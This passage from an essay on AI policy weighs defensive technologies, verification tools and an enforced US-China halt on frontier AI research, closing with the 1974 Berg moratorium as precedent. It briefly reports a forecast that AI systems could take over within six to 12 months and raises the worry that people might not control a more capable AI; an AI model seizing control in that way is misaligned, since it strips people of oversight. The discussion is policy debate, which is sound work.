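### Favouring technologies that protect people

Governments and investors could also speed up defensive inventions instead of slowing everything else. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for this in a 2023 essay, calling it "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. His examples included better ventilation and vaccines against pandemics, and more secure software. Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly call for faster development of technologies that help society withstand disruption and recover from it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They looked for measures that would be worthwhile even if the worst predictions about AI proved wrong.

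Cleaner indoor air is a good example of defensive technology, because it would prevent ordinary infections as well as reduce the harm from an engineered virus. Defensive technology also needs no agreement with China, and it creates companies that profit from safety, as the makers of CFC substitutes did.

Its main limitation is that many technologies, including AI that finds software flaws, are useful for both defence and attack, so who gets access first may matter more than whether a technology is called defensive. Installing a defence can also take much longer than inventing it. Defences such as air filters and software proofs would not restore workers' bargaining power or guarantee that people could control an AI more capable than themselves.

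Fist and colleagues also recommend work on verification tools that would let governments check each other's AI development without relying on trust. A lasting agreement on pacing is unlikely without such tools, though they wouldn't protect anyone directly.

### An enforced halt

Some researchers consider all of these measures too weak. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that in November Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, also called for a pause until safety and security are much better. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Mother Jones describes warnings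 about the next few months as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* describes a possible agreement in which the US and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years and check for cheating, while people continued to use existing AI. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* likens the plan to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest. But the article also argues that today's models could support years of economic growth, which weakens the claim that a pause would give up most of AI's benefits.

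A halt would give the broadest protection, because it would postpone unforeseen dangers as well as known ones. It would also delay new medical treatments, and people would die as a result. Amodei rejects a halt partly for this reason and partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. The second objection applies mainly to a halt by the United States alone, but even a joint halt would fail if one side could train models in secret. Because very few manufacturers make chips for advanced AI, inspectors could in principle track where the chips go. Better algorithms would be much harder to detect, and they could gradually let a country that cheated achieve more with fewer chips.

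In July 1974 a group led by the biologist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that moved genes between organisms. Researchers appear to have complied, and the pause lasted until scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. The pause was a small sacrifice for the biologists because they gave up only a few months of publicly funded research, and the genetic engineering industry did not yet exist.
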